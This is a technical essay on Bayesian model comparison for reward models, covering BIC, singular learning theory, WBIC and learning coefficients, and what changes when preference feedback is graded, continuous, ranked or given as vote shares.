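The free energy F is −ln p(D), so a lower free energy means more evidence. If two models start out equally probable and one has a free energy 3 nats lower, the odds in its favour are e³, or about 20 to 1.

### How averaging penalises flexibility

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers. Model A assumes that they choose at random, so it gives any sequence of ten choices a probability of 1/1,024. Model B has one parameter, the probability of choosing the first answer, and its prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If all ten annotators choose the first answer, B gives the data a probability of 1/11, and the odds are 93 to 1 in B's favour.

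If the annotators split five to five, B's best setting is ½, where it fits as well as A. Averaged over its prior, however, B gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/2,772. The odds are now 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, because B's prior covers many settings that fit the data poorly. The averaging penalises the extra parameter by ln 2.7, or about 1 nat, without a separate penalty term.

The evidence is also the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each comparison's outcome, given the outcomes before it. In the unanimous case, B's probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11.

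### BIC and its failure

With many parameters the integral has no exact formula. The usual shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978. Near the best-fitting setting θ̂, the total loss rises roughly as a quadratic:

loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ̂) + (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂),

where n is the number of comparisons and J is the average curvature. The likelihood then has the shape of a normal distribution, and integrating it over d parameters gives

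F ≈ loss(θ̂) + (d/2) ln n − (d/2) ln 2π + ½ ln det J − ln p(θ̂).

Only the first two terms grow with n, so BIC keeps those and drops the rest:

BIC = loss(θ̂) + (d/2) ln n.

BIC's penalty is ½ ln n per parameter because n comparisons determine a parameter to within about 1/√n, so the share of its prior that still fits the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For the five-to-five split, the BIC penalty is ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats, close to the exact value of 1.00.

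The derivation assumes a regular model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives two conditions for regularity: different parameters must make different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply predictions respond to small parameter changes, must be positive definite. The approximation also needs enough data for the likelihood to form a single narrow peak.

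For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 77,000 comparisons, the BIC penalty is 4 billion × ln 77,000, or about 45 billion nats. Random guessing has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats per comparison, so even perfect prediction gains only about 53,000 nats over chance. BIC would therefore rank random guessing above any reward model with more than about 9,500 parameters, however accurate it was.

The approximation is at fault. The true free energy can't exceed the loss averaged over the prior. If score gaps under the prior have an average size of 1 and are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average loss is at most 1.19 nats per comparison, or 92,000 nats in total.

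In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue that using BIC to reject deep networks is a serious mathematical error. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so J has directions of zero curvature and ln det J is minus infinity. They show that the Fisher information matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

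### Measuring volume instead of counting parameters

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, handles such models by measuring how much of the prior still fits the data. Let K(θ) be the expected loss per comparison above the lowest the model can reach. After n comparisons, settings with K far above 1/n have lost nearly all their posterior weight, so the evidence depends on the share of the prior where K is below about 1/n. With d ordinary parameters, this share shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), which gives BIC's charge. In a singular model it shrinks in proportion to

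n^(−κ) (ln n)^(m−1).

Here κ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. (The literature writes λ for the learning coefficient, but λ is already the strength of a penalty.) Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

F = loss(θ₀) + κ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder,

where θ₀ is a setting with the lowest expected loss and the remainder does not keep growing with n. If some setting of the parameters matches people's choice probabilities exactly, κ is at most d/2.

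Suppose the score gap is ab in every pair and people are indifferent. For small gaps, K is approximately (ab)²/8. This is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings are the two axes on a graph of a against b. Watanabe's definition gives a value of ½ for each of the squared factors, a² and b². The learning coefficient is the smallest of these values, so κ = ½, and the multiplicity is the number of factors that share it, so m = 2.

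The ln ln n term comes from the extra volume near the centre of the cross. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that |ab| is below a small number ε is ε(1 + ln(1/ε)), whereas the probability that a single uniform parameter is within ε of zero is ε. The table compares the formulas at n = 77,000 with direct integration using these uniform priors and the expected loss.

| Model | Formula | Charge | Direct integration |
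|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary parameters, as BIC treats a and b | ln n | 11.3 nats | 9.4 nats |
| One ordinary parameter | ½ ln n | 5.6 nats | 4.7 nats |
| The product ab | ½ ln n − ln ln n | 3.2 nats | 3.0 nats |

The product has two parameters but incurs a smaller penalty than one ordinary parameter. The size of the penalty depends on people's true preferences as well as the model. If people have a real preference with a gap of 0.5, the parameter settings that match it exactly form smooth curves, m falls to 1 and the penalty rises to 5.6 nats. Murfet and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks, where simpler true functions had lower learning coefficients.

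Redundancy does not always reduce the penalty this much. *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) reproduces Aoyagi's exact coefficients for a linear model that multiplies two matrices, as a LoRA adapter does. For a rank-16 change to a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, d/2 is 131,072. The formula gives κ = 65,504 if the best change is zero and 130,944 if it has the full rank of 16. Even the lower value means a penalty of 737,000 nats at n = 77,000, about 14 times what perfect prediction could gain. The coefficient for a reward model may be much lower, because Aoyagi's formula assumes that we observe all 8,192 outputs of the matrix, while a comparison gives us only one choice. A penalty this large also suggests that 77,000 comparisons are too few for a formula derived for unlimited data.

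### WBIC

The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids calculating it. Raise the likelihood to a power b between 0 and 1, so that each comparison counts as a fraction b of one. The free energy equals the average loss under the resulting posterior, averaged again over all values of b from 0 to 1. Watanabe proves that one value of b gives the free energy exactly, and that this value approaches 1/ln n as the data grow. WBIC is therefore the average total loss under the posterior with

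b = 1/ln n.

At n = 77,000, b is 0.089, so each comparison gets about an eleventh of its usual weight. The method works because the average loss at power b exceeds the lowest loss by about κ/b, and setting b to 1/ln n makes this excess about κ ln n. The method needs one run of posterior sampling instead of many.

WBIC is noisy when κ is large. For a model that can match the truth exactly, Watanabe's expansion includes a random term with a standard deviation of up to √(κ ln n / 2), or 75 nats for κ = 1,000 at n = 77,000. In some models this term disappears. His proof also requires a condition that can fail when a model is both singular and unable to match the truth. Reward models are probably both, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences.

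*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) shows that WBIC overestimates the evidence, and proposes a correction. On two regression models of the strength of pine timber, WBIC overestimated the log evidence by 2.0 and 2.4 nats, and the correction reduced both errors. But model comparison depends on the difference in log evidence between models, and the correction made the estimate of that difference worse. The true difference was 8.4 nats, while WBIC gave 8.8 and the corrected version gave 9.3.

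Liu and Suzuki object that the choice of b can change the winner. In simulated data with two clusters, WBIC correctly selected two with b = 1/ln n but three with b = 10/ln n. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Watanabe's definition fixes b at 1/ln n, and multiplying b by ten cuts the complexity penalty to a tenth. However, even with b = 1/ln n, the correct answer won by only 0.24 nats.

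### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a large network, but it is possible to sample near the trained weights θ*. The distribution is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−b × loss(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where γ controls how strongly the second term pulls samples back towards θ*. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each one. Since the average loss exceeds its minimum by about κ/b, a local learning coefficient can be estimated as

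κ ≈ b × (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*).

In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) point out that these samplers are not guaranteed to converge and can be demanding to calibrate. Their algorithm computes exact learning coefficients for a broad class of two-parameter models, which researchers can use to test samplers. Adding layers lowered the coefficient in some of their networks, so depth, like the parameter count, is an unreliable guide to complexity.

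The pull towards θ* also biases the estimate. An ordinary direction should contribute ½ to κ, but it contributes only ¼ if γ is as large as the curvature from the weighted data. A weaker pull reduces this bias but lets the sampler move into other regions. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, as it often does after a single pass over the data, the samples can have a lower average loss than θ*, which makes the estimate negative.

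### Using the local posterior to edit a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled a local posterior for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. They used the samples to change the training data so that the model would rely less on length and formatting.

They first trained the model on 74,508 pairs from Skywork's dataset, after removing 2,504 whose two responses had become identical through truncation. They then drew samples near the trained weights. For every training pair, they measured how its loss varied across the samples together with the loss on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. If a pair's loss tends to be high when the loss on hard pairs is high, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on hard pairs. Formally, the expected effect of extra weight on a pair is

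−Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss).

Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower loss on normal and hard pairs. They computed the smallest overall change in the weights on the training pairs that should achieve this, then trained a new model from Gemma on the reweighted data. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five subject areas. The figures are averages over five seeds.

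| Test | Original weights | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The three-part target raised accuracy by 14.2 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 14.0 points on easy ones. The batch penalty on scores produced the same kind of trade-off. The fifteen-part target improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

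On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the three-part target cut accuracy on easy pairs by 44 points. Wang and colleagues used the weights to help trace much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on hard pairs.

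The team used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither is a fully independent check. The theory predicts the effect of small changes in the weights, but these changes were large, so the team had to find a useful strength by experiment. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The same weights raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

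This is a way to diagnose and edit a single reward model. Wang and colleagues did not compute the evidence for any model or use it to rank models. Their sampler weighted each comparison by 0.004, far less than the 0.089 that WBIC requires, so its average loss is not a WBIC estimate either.

### How much does the prior decide?

In the training pairs described earlier, the correct answer is always 100 words longer and annotators choose it 88 per cent of the time. We can compare a model that scores only correctness with one that scores only length, giving each a single weight with a standard normal prior. If length is measured in hundreds of words, both models need a weight of 2 and have the same evidence. If it is measured in thousands of words, the length model needs a weight of 20, which is extremely improbable under its prior. After a million comparisons, the correctness model's log evidence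 is higher by almost 200 nats, whereas with length in units of 50 words, the length model's is higher by 0.8 nats. Both models make the same predictions on these pairs whichever unit is used, so the difference in evidence comes entirely from the prior.

Defenders of singular learning theory can correctly reply that κ hardly depends on the prior, provided the prior does not rule out the best settings. But the prior also affects the remainder in the free-energy formula, which can be large in a large network. Widening the prior by 1 per cent adds about 0.01 nats to the free energy for each direction that the data determine well. With 77,000 such directions, this adds 770 nats, as much as raising the loss on every comparison by 0.01. A developer can instead choose the prior's width by maximising the evidence, which removes one arbitrary number but still assumes that the same width suits every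 weight.

### Does more evidence mean better predictions?

Lotfi and co-authors (2022) objected that the marginal likelihood can fail to track generalisation. This can happen because the marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, including early ones made when the model had seen almost no data.

Bayesian model comparison can favour the reward model that predicts worse at the end of training. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.55 nats over 77,000 comparisons. Another has a poor prior and averages 0.90 nats over the first 10,000 comparisons, then 0.52 over the rest. Their total losses, or free energies, are 42,350 and 43,840 nats, so the evidence favours the first model by 1,490 nats. But the second now predicts better, and a policy will be trained against the finished reward model.

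One remedy is to add up only the later predictions. This reduces the influence of the prior and makes the calculation close to ordinary testing on held-out comparisons.

### More parameters than comparisons

BIC and the free-energy formula are approximations for a fixed model as the number of comparisons grows. Reward models usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons in their training data, so the terms these formulas drop may be larger than the ones they keep.

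For a linear scalar head on frozen features, a Laplace approximation avoids this problem. With the Hessian H from the Laplace posterior and a squared penalty of strength λ,

F ≈ loss(θ̂) + (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² + ½ ln det(H/λ),

where θ̂ now minimises the penalised loss. A direction that no comparison affects has a curvature of λ and adds ½ ln(λ/λ) = 0. At most n directions can therefore add to the charge, however many features the head has. In the example of ten unanimous comparisons with λ = 1, the formula gives 3.55 nats, and numerical integration gives 3.54.

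Developers could use this to compare values of λ or different sets of frozen features. But if someone has already tuned the features on the same comparisons, the result doesn't account for the flexibility used in that tuning. The approximation also fails when it covers two adjacent layers, because changes in one layer's weights can offset changes in the other's. In small networks, Murfet and colleagues found that Laplace approximations had errors at least ten times as large as those of other approximate Bayesian methods.

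### Trained networks and posteriors

The evidence averages over all parameter settings, but training produces only one. In singular models, this difference matters even with unlimited data. Murfet and colleagues explain that, with n data points, the expected prediction error of the full Bayesian average is about κ/n, where κ is the learning coefficient. The error of a single best-fitting network is C/n, and C is generally larger than κ. A low learning coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that the network a developer trains will predict well.

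Joar Skalse, who has studied which changes to a reward function can be detected from preference data, rejects the broader complaint that gradient training is unlike Bayesian inference. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he argues that the two are empirically quite similar. This argument is weaker for reward models, which often take only a few hundred small steps from pretrained weights and may never reach the region where the posterior is concentrated.

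### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple reward?

Skalse mainly argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. How a network generalises depends on its prior and on which functions its parameters produce, and he argues that the theory abstracts away from both. A low learning coefficient need not correspond to a simple function.

He illustrates this with a degree-four polynomial whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters, and claims that a complicated solution has a lower learning coefficient than the simplest one. This appears to be wrong in detail. Under Watanabe's definition, each polynomial coefficient, zero or not, adds ½ to the learning coefficient κ, so κ is 5/2 for every polynomial if the data determine all five coefficients. The multiplicity is 11 for a constant and 7 for x⁴, which favours the constant.

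The general criticism still applies, however. In his reply, Murfet was unsure about the example but agreed that one could build a model in which the simpler function has the higher coefficient. He answered that the coefficient measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model's parameters, not the length of the shortest program for that function.

Suppose a reward model can fit the confounded training pairs by detecting either correctness or length, and detecting correctness constrains ten more directions in the weights. The region of weights that uses length then has a coefficient lower by 5, so the free-energy formula favours it by 5 ln n, or 56 nats at 77,000 comparisons. At a million such comparisons, the lead grows to 69 nats, although none of them distinguishes the two cues. In a linear model, the posterior would remain uncertain about which cue to use.

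Skalse's preferred explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, simple functions will usually have low coefficients, as he expects. But length is a simpler feature than correctness by almost any measure, so favouring simple functions would not stop a reward model from rewarding length instead of correctness.

### Held-out comparisons as the alternative

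Testing on held-out comparisons requires no prior and no posterior sampling, and it evaluates the network that the developer will use. Setting aside 2,000 of 77,000 comparisons removes under 3 per cent of the training data. If two reward models disagree on 200 of the 2,000 held-out pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Developers should also compare held-out loss, because accuracy does not measure overconfidence.

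The evidence can still separate models that held-out comparisons cannot. In the earlier example with a million confounded comparisons, λ = 1 and λ = 100 gave the same predictions on familiar pairs but very different uncertainty on a new one. The log evidence is about 97 nats higher for λ = 1, because the prior under λ = 100 makes a gap of 2 almost impossible. Choosing the model with the higher evidence would therefore rightly reject the overconfident posterior. This works only because the model uses one λ for both weights, so the size of the gap in the tested direction also determines the uncertainty in the untested one.

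Neither method corrects a preference for length that the annotators share, because using length to predict their choices raises both the evidence and held-out accuracy. Collecting comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter is more effective. Each time annotators choose a correct answer that is 100 words shorter than the incorrect one, the evidence for a model that scores only correctness rises by 2 nats relative to a model that scores only length.

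## What changes when the feedback is graded or continuous?

Fitting a binary comparison perfectly improves a reward model's log-likelihood by at most 0.69 nats over chance. Other kinds of feedback may have no such limit, or may not consist of separate pieces of evidence. Four departures from repeated binary comparisons cause different problems.

| Departure | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
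| Graded labels | Ratings, slider positions, strengths of preference, vote shares | Gains from an exact fit may have no limit |
| Continuous inputs | A robot's path across a kitchen | There are infinitely many possible items to score |
| Continuous streams | A viewer turns a dial while a robot works | Successive readings mostly repeat one another |
| Unique responses | Two chatbot answers that nobody will see again | Only the model's smoothness links one comparison to another |

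Continuous inputs and continuous feedback can occur separately. When someone picks the better of two robot movements, the input is continuous but the label is binary, so the 0.69-nat limit still holds.

### Why an exact fit can outweigh any penalty

Suppose a reward model predicts ratings, and each rating y equals the score r plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. For n ratings, the loss is

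n ln s + (1 / 2s²) Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² + (n/2) ln 2π.

If training also fits s, its best value is the root mean square of the residuals. The middle term then equals n/2, so only n ln s changes as the fit improves. Cutting the residual from 0.1 to 0.01 on 1,000 ratings gains 1,000 × ln 10 = 2,303 nats, and cutting it again to 0.001 gains another 2,303. With 1,000 binary labels, a perfect fit gains at most 693 nats over chance.

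The difference arises because this loss uses a probability density, which can exceed 1. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 peaks at about 40, and a narrower curve peaks higher.

A penalty tuned on choices can therefore fail on ratings. Suppose memorising the quirks of 1,000 labels requires weights that add 1,000 nats to the penalty. Memorising then never lowers the penalised loss on choices, but it does on ratings once the typical residual shrinks by a factor of more than 2.7, for example from 0.1 to 0.03.

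The penalty also weakens as the fit improves. For a given s, minimising the loss plus λΩ is the same as minimising half the squared error plus λs²Ω. When s falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the effective penalty falls by a factor of 100, which allows an even closer fit.

Training on squared error avoids this spiral by fixing s in advance. If the loss is half the squared error, s is 1, and removing residuals of 0.1 from 1,000 ratings gains only 5 nats. But if the real noise is 0.1, the ratings have a hundredth of the influence they should have, and a λ that suits choices will be far too strong for ratings.

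### Limiting the gain

A noise floor sets a minimum value for s, the assumed standard deviation of the noise in the ratings. If the floor is 0.1 and a model's residuals are also 0.1, then fitting 1,000 ratings perfectly would raise the log-likelihood by at most 500 nats. Developers can choose the floor by asking people to rate the same responses twice. If the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of d, the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of about d/√2.

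People's preferences are often less consistent than a model's close fit to them would imply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard and the two sessions independent, participants would have chosen the response they generally favoured 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that matched much more than 80 per cent of their individual choices would then be fitting noise.

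A prior on the noise discourages small values of s without forbidding them. Take an inverse-gamma prior, a standard choice for a variance, that is as strong as m earlier ratings with residuals of size s₀. Averaging over s turns the loss into

((n + m) / 2) ln(m s₀² + Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)²) + constant,

which stays finite even when every residual is zero. The strength of the prior matters a great deal. With s₀ = 0.1 and m = 10, removing residuals of 0.1 from 1,000 ratings still gains 2,331 nats. With m = 1,000, it gains 693, which happens to be the limit for 1,000 choices.

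The other remedy is to replace the density with the probability of the value that was actually recorded. If a slider moves in steps of ε, that probability is

P(y) = Φ((y + ε/2 − r) / s) − Φ((y − ε/2 − r) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Minimum description length, which selects the model that gives the shortest combined message for the model and the data, treats ratings this way because a message can hold only finitely many digits. A value with probability P takes −ln P nats to encode, so the loss can't fall below zero. When ε and s are both 0.1, the average loss is about 1.46 nats per rating, and a perfect fit to 1,000 ratings gains at most 1,460.

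The limit depends on how precisely the ratings are recorded. If software stores the same slider positions to three decimal places, the possible gain rises to about 6,000 nats, even though the raters are no more precise. In that case, a developer would still need a noise floor or an informative prior.

### Units and transformations

Converting ratings from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100 divides every density by 100, so the loss on 1,000 ratings rises by 4,605 nats. The rise is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models. But we also have to convert the noise floor and any priors to the new scale. If a floor of 0.1 stays at 0.1 instead of becoming 10, it is effectively a hundred times lower.

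The units don't cancel when a density is compared with a probability. With s = 0.1, a ratings model has an average loss of −0.88 nats per rating, or −884 in total. On the longer scale, its total loss is 3,721 nats. Whether it appears to beat a model of 1,000 choices with a loss of 600 nats therefore depends on the units, and the two losses are computed on different data anyway.

Transforming the ratings requires a correction called the Jacobian. If a model predicts z = g(y) instead of y, its density for the original rating is

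p(y) = p(z) |g′(y)|.

Suppose one model predicts ratings near 50 with a noise of 10 points, and another predicts their logarithms with a noise of 0.2. The second model's noise is about 20 per cent of the rating, or 10 points, so the models are about equally precise. But if their log-likelihoods are compared directly, the second appears better by ln(10/0.2) = 3.9 nats per rating, or 3,912 over 1,000 ratings. Multiplying the second model's density by the slope of ln y, which is 1/50 at y = 50, removes this spurious lead.

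The Jacobian correction matters most when the model learns the transformation during training. Without it, a model that divides each rater's scores by a learned factor to put everyone on a common scale can make the factors very large, which shrinks all the ratings towards zero and leaves almost no residual. Multiplying the predictions by each rater's factor instead avoids this, because the density still refers to the original ratings. Probabilities of recorded values don't need a Jacobian, because the probability that a rating falls between 45 and 55 is the same in any units.

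### Labels with a few ordered levels

Most strength labels have only a few levels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model them with ordinal regression. An annotator perceives the score gap t plus logistic noise, and thresholds divide the line into levels. The probability of the level between thresholds a and b is

σ(b − t) − σ(a − t).

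For example, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and a score gap of 2, the model predicts "much better" 50 per cent of the time, "slightly better" 32 per cent and "about the same" 11 per cent. The model learns the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how much wider a gap "much better" implies than "slightly better".

Having a fixed number of levels limits the gain in log-likelihood but not the size of the scores. Perfect prediction of 1,000 five-level labels gains at most 1,609 nats over assigning each level equal probability. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution places every training gap between the right thresholds, the unregularised problem has unbounded solutions. Multiplying the scores and thresholds by the same factor greater than one moves every gap further from the nearest threshold, much as widening the gaps does with separable comparisons.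 Models of ordinal data therefore need a penalty on the scores and thresholds, whereas models of continuous ratings need a lower limit on the noise.

*WildReward* (2026) applies ordinal regression to users' reactions in real conversations, on four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Training the reward model this way doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced. However, the reward is the expected level on a scale of 1 to 4, which counts the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 3 to 4. A policy trained to maximise the average reward would therefore get equal credit for either step.

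### When no item appears twice

A model with infinitely many possible inputs is not necessarily too flexible. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a robot that learns from a potentially infinite set of trajectories, each summarised by a short list of features. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, there are only five weights to learn, and every comparison provides evidence about all trajectories.

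Text isn't continuous, but it has a similar problem because preference datasets rarely include the same response twice, whereas chess ratings are based on many games per player. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that estimating separate scores for N responses would take at least on the order of N ln N comparisons. For 80,000 responses, that is roughly 900,000 comparisons, up to a constant factor, but a dataset that uses each response once has only 40,000.

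Reward modelling works because the network assigns similar scores to responses with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns the right preference probabilities as data accumulate, provided the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding. Under favourable regularity conditions, their error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

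n^(−2β / (2β + d)),

where β measures smoothness and d is the dimension of the embedding.

The theorem explains why smoothness is necessary, but it gives almost no guarantee for a large embedding. With β = 2 and d = 4, the bound falls as 1/√n. With d = 8,192, 40,000 comparisons reduce it by only half a per cent. If reward models learn from so few comparisons, preferences must depend on far fewer directions than the embedding contains, or pretraining must have arranged those directions helpfully.

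The same argument implies that the answers being compared need not share a prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can improve reward models. Such comparisons would also help determine the constant that ordinary preference data leave free for each prompt. However, annotators would have to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good proof, and their answers may depend on how much they value the prompts.

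### What does n count?

BIC, WBIC and the balance between a summed loss and a fixed penalty all depend on sample size, and all can go wrong if the observations are not independent. For example, a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Thirty-six independent binary choices could carry up to 25 nats of information, but the ranking carries at most 12.8, because it is one of 9! = 362,880 possible orders.

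OpenAI met this problem when training InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. When the team shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. The team then put all the pairs from one ranking into the same update and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting, improved validation accuracy and loss, and meant the network had to process each response only once.

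As Lambert notes, averaging also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. But it gives a ranking of nine no more weight than a ranking of four, which can carry only 3.2 nats. A likelihood for the whole ranking would handle both. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on:

P(ranking) = Π e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ), with j running over the responses not yet chosen.

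For equal scores, this gives 1/9!, as it should.

The effective sample size, like an ensemble's effective size, is the number of independent observations that would be as informative. For a steady stream in which successive readings have correlation φ, the effective size for estimating an average is approximately

n (1 − φ) / (1 + φ).

Suppose a viewer turns a dial for a minute to show how well a robot is doing, and the correlation between readings decays with a time constant of five seconds.

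| Readings per second | n | φ | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.819 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.980 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 0.998 | 6.0 |

Sampling faster adds rows to the dataset but almost no information. In a penalised loss that treats the readings as independent, going from one reading per second to a hundred is equivalent to dividing λ by 100. It can also make BIC accept a parameter it would otherwise reject. Suppose an extra parameter improves the fit by 0.02 nats per reading. At one reading per second, it gains 1.2 nats over 60 readings, less than the BIC penalty of ½ ln 60 = 2.0. At a hundred per second, the apparent gain over 6,000 readings is 120 nats and the penalty is only 4.3, so BIC accepts the parameter.

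Labels from one person can overlap in the same way. The formula for an ensemble's effective size, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), also applies here, with J as the number of labels per rater and ρ as the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred labels from one rater are worth about nine from different people for estimating what people in general prefer. The same hundred labels may tell a developer a great deal about that one rater, so the right n depends on whose preferences the developer wants to estimate.

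### What does a strength label add?

Graded labels mainly provide information about the size of score gaps. In the earlier gamble, even error-free rankings could not show whether a win was worth 11 or 9. Two slider ratings could, if the rater moves the slider in proportion to the reward gap. The rating for the win over the safe result would be 1.1 times the rating for the safe result over the loss if the win was worth 11, and 0.9 times if it was worth 9.

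Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested a slider for comparing pairs of robot trajectories. Their model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the reward gap until it saturates at −1 or 1. They add normal noise and calculate a probability for each position the slider's step size allows, which avoids an unbounded density.

In a driving simulation with ten features, the learned weights aligned more closely with the true ones when feedback came from the slider than from a three-way choice of "first", "second" or "about equal". After 20 questions chosen to be informative, alignment averaged 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice, where 1 is perfect. With random questions, the averages were 0.75 and 0.64.

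Participants then trained a robot to serve a drink in two experiments, one with 18 people and the other with 14. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later slider answers significantly better than ten three-way choices did. However, participants did not rate the trajectories that resulted from the slider significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

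Noise may account for part of the weaker result with people. The simulation used a noise of 0.1, while the team assumed 0.35 for people, based on pilot trials. If the noiseless positions were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a slider answer with a noise of 0.1 would carry at most 1.7 nats of information, compared with 0.6 for a two-way choice with the same noise. With a noise of 0.35, the figures fall to 0.64 and 0.38. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the high noise may mean their model of how people use the slider is wrong.

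For language models, *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares three ways of training on pairs labelled "slightly better", "better" or "much better", with strengths m of 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores m. A margin loss, −log σ(gap − m), asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The paper's own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

loss = −m log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

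A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 6,766 pairs scored 92.7 on RewardBench with the scaled loss and 91.5 with each of the other losses. The difference is modest for a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, and the team also used RewardBench scores to choose checkpoints.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither modified loss corresponds to a model of how people assign strengths. Under the margin loss, for example, the quantities used as probabilities for the six possible labels add up to 2.14 instead of 1 when the gap is 3.

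Scaling the loss has the same effect as counting a strong preference three times. If the same option in a pair is always preferred, the best gap is infinite at any strength, so strength matters only when something else limits the gap. With a squared penalty of λ = 0.1, the best gaps for strengths 1, 2 and 3 are 1.63, 2.13 and 2.43.

When annotators disagree, the scaled loss can also overturn a majority. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, 70 annotators slightly prefer the concise answer and 30 much prefer the detailed one. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for increasingly strong preferences, the totals are 70 and 90, so the detailed answer wins. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but the choice of weights determines how much more.

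Separate ratings can fix the constant for each prompt, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 gives scores with the same meaning on every prompt, so a developer can keep all answers that score above 3. By contrast, the scores of the team's best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. The regression model was about as accurate as the scaled Bradley-Terry model, at 93.0. But ratings on a five-point scale miss small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one 45.5 per cent of the time.

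### Matching vote shares

If several annotators judge the same pair, the share p who choose the first response is itself a graded label. Training on

−p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log σ(−t)

gives a best gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 70 per cent share gives a gap of 0.85 instead of an infinite one. Unlike label smoothing, this softens each target according to how much people disagreed about that pair.

But a few votes give a poor estimate of the share. If 70 per cent of people prefer a response, four annotators will be unanimous about a quarter of the time, which makes the fitted reward gap infinite again. The standard error of the share is 23 percentage points with four annotators and 14 with ten.

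A vote share also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer a response. A 70 to 30 split might mean that everyone slightly favours the first response, or that 70 per cent of people love it and the rest hate it. Bradley-Terry assigns both cases a gap of 0.85, whereas individual slider answers would differ between them.

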